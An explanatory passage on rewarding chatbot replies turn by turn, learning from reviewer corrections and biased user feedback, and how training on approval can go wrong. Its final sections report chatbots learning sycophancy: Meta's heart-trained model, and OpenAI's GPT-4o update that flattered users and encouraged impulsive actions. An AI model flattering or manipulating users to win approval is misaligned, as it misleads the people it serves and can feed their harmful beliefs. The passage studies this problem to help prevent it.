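Some good replies get a bad reaction at first. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in emotional support conversations. After every reply, a judge model estimates how far a simulated user is from having the support they need. The reply's immediate reward is the reduction in that distance, and its longer-term reward also includes later reductions.

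Suppose asking the woman about her extra tablets upsets her, so the distance rises from 8 to 9, but she then explains her worries and it falls to 4. The question's immediate reward is −1. If later progress counts in full, its longer-term reward is −1 + 5 = 4. Zhang and colleagues put both kinds of reward on a common scale and combine them:

credit for a reply = α × longer-term reward + (1 − α) × immediate reward

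The developer chooses the weight α, between 0 and 1. Using the change in distance rather than the distance itself stops a poor reply from earning credit just because the conversation was already going well.

Their largest model scored 84.2 on a test of emotional support, compared with 73.6 after training on session scores alone and 68.9 before training. The users in this test were simulated too. *EIBench* (2026) similarly rewards changes in a simulated user's emotions and relationship with the chatbot. Both methods depend on measuring the right kind of progress, since flattery can also make a user feel better.

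For clarifying questions, *ECHO* (2026) measures progress by how many possibilities a turn eliminates:

reward = (possibilities before − possibilities after) / possibilities before

If a high bill has six possible causes and the customer's answer leaves two, the question scores 4/6, or about 0.67. This works well when someone can list the possible causes, as with a phone bill, but few people who ask for marriage advice have a problem whose possible causes anyone could list.

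### What live corrections leave out

All these methods can go wrong if the labels come from an unrepresentative set of conversations. Live corrections come almost entirely from turns that a monitor flagged or a reviewer happened to watch. If reviewers add a crisis hotline to 100 flagged replies and the model trains only on those, it may learn to add one whenever a user sounds unhappy. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), a robotics paper, warns that leaving out a robot's own uncorrected runs can change its behaviour substantially and produce different failures. It proposes training on both the uncorrected runs and the corrections, with extra weight on the corrections.

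For finished sessions, a team can correct uneven sampling with weights, as it does when estimating the failure rate. In the earlier example with two pools, each reviewed session would count as 2.5 sessions in training if it was flagged and 47.5 if it wasn't. But weights can't correct for turns that nobody could have reviewed, so a service that relies on live corrections also needs labels from a random sample.

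User ratings need a similar correction. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes estimating quality from how often users give a thumbs up and how much more readily they give a thumbs down. In the earlier example, dividing the 44 thumbs up by 5% and the 24 thumbs down by 20% gives 880 satisfied users and 120 dissatisfied ones. This recovers the true satisfaction rate of 88%, but not the success rate of 80%, because 80 of the satisfied users didn't know their sessions had failed.

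The conversation may also have gone wrong before the turn where the reviewer steps in. *Q-OIL* (2026), another robotics paper, found that people react to progress over a short period as well as to the latest bad action. A reviewer who takes over the sedative conversation at turn 6 may also be reacting to turns 3 to 5. Asking the reviewer afterwards to mark the first wrong turn would produce a better training label.

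A correction may also fail to improve the response. When physicians edited g-AMIE's diagnoses, for example, they worsened more of them than they improved. *RLIF* (2023) suggests that robots can learn from imperfect corrections by treating the intervention itself as a penalty, without assuming that the person's next action was nearly ideal. A chatbot trained this way would learn to avoid whatever made the reviewer step in, but not to copy the edit.

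Reviewers who edit a draft may keep more of it than they should. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, notes that people who see a single text may overlook better alternatives, and that a suggested text can change how they write. A team could have some reviewers write their own reply before seeing the chatbot's, then compare their corrections with those of the other reviewers.

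### When an edit changes the rest of the session

After a reviewer edits a reply, the user responds to the edited version, and the session may reach a point the chatbot would never have reached on its own. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026) describes the same problem when a person takes over from a robot. Only the first few actions after the switch directly correct the robot's mistakes, because later ones start from situations the robot wouldn't have reached.

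The final score then partly reflects the reviewer's work. Suppose sessions that get into trouble succeed 30% of the time without help and 80% of the time with a reviewer's edit. If every turn is credited with the 80% success rate, the replies that caused the trouble are scored too highly, and the model learns to rely on edits it may not get.

Splitting the session at the edit is safer. The chatbot's draft and the reviewer's version form a preference pair for that turn. Replies after the edit can share the final score, since the chatbot wrote them in response to the conversation it was given. To score the earlier replies, the team can restart the conversation from the unedited draft with a simulated user and measure how often the chatbot succeeds without help, as Canale and Soulis did with their agents.

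### Learning to please the person who rates

A model can also raise its score without becoming more useful. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* at Meta, whose chatbot lets users add a heart to a reply. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a chatbot. In a live test, a chatbot trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them, and one trained with a larger weight received 28% more.

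Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages. At that rate, a 28% increase means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. The training also made replies in general more cheerful, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, since users rarely give those a heart. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot could learn to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

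Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. A reward model that accurately predicts what users like is therefore not necessarily a safe goal for training. Han and colleagues preferred the smaller weight, which increased hearts with little loss of helpfulness.

The same thing can happen with professional reviewers who prefer confident answers or long apologies. One check is to keep a second group of reviewers whose labels never enter the training data and give them a stricter task, such as checking facts or the real outcome. If the first group's scores rise and the second group's don't, the model is probably learning to please the first group.

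### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

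Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares versions with real users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model based on these favourable results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

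An A/B test based on users' approval was unlikely to catch this problem, because training had rewarded that same approval. The testers provided a separate check.

Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour warned that the new version was too sycophantic, and that this version had won its A/B tests because users came back more often. If that is right, the team found the problem and management overruled them, so a better test might not have changed the decision.

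OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. The earlier model also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder, and ChatGPT was encouraging Allan Brooks's delusions in May.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block an update's launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try updates early and comment on them.

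OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with users who enjoy a flattering reply and regret it a week later, but not with users who never discover that the chatbot misled them. If the company measures satisfaction by how often people return, users who have become dependent on the chatbot will appear to be the most satisfied.
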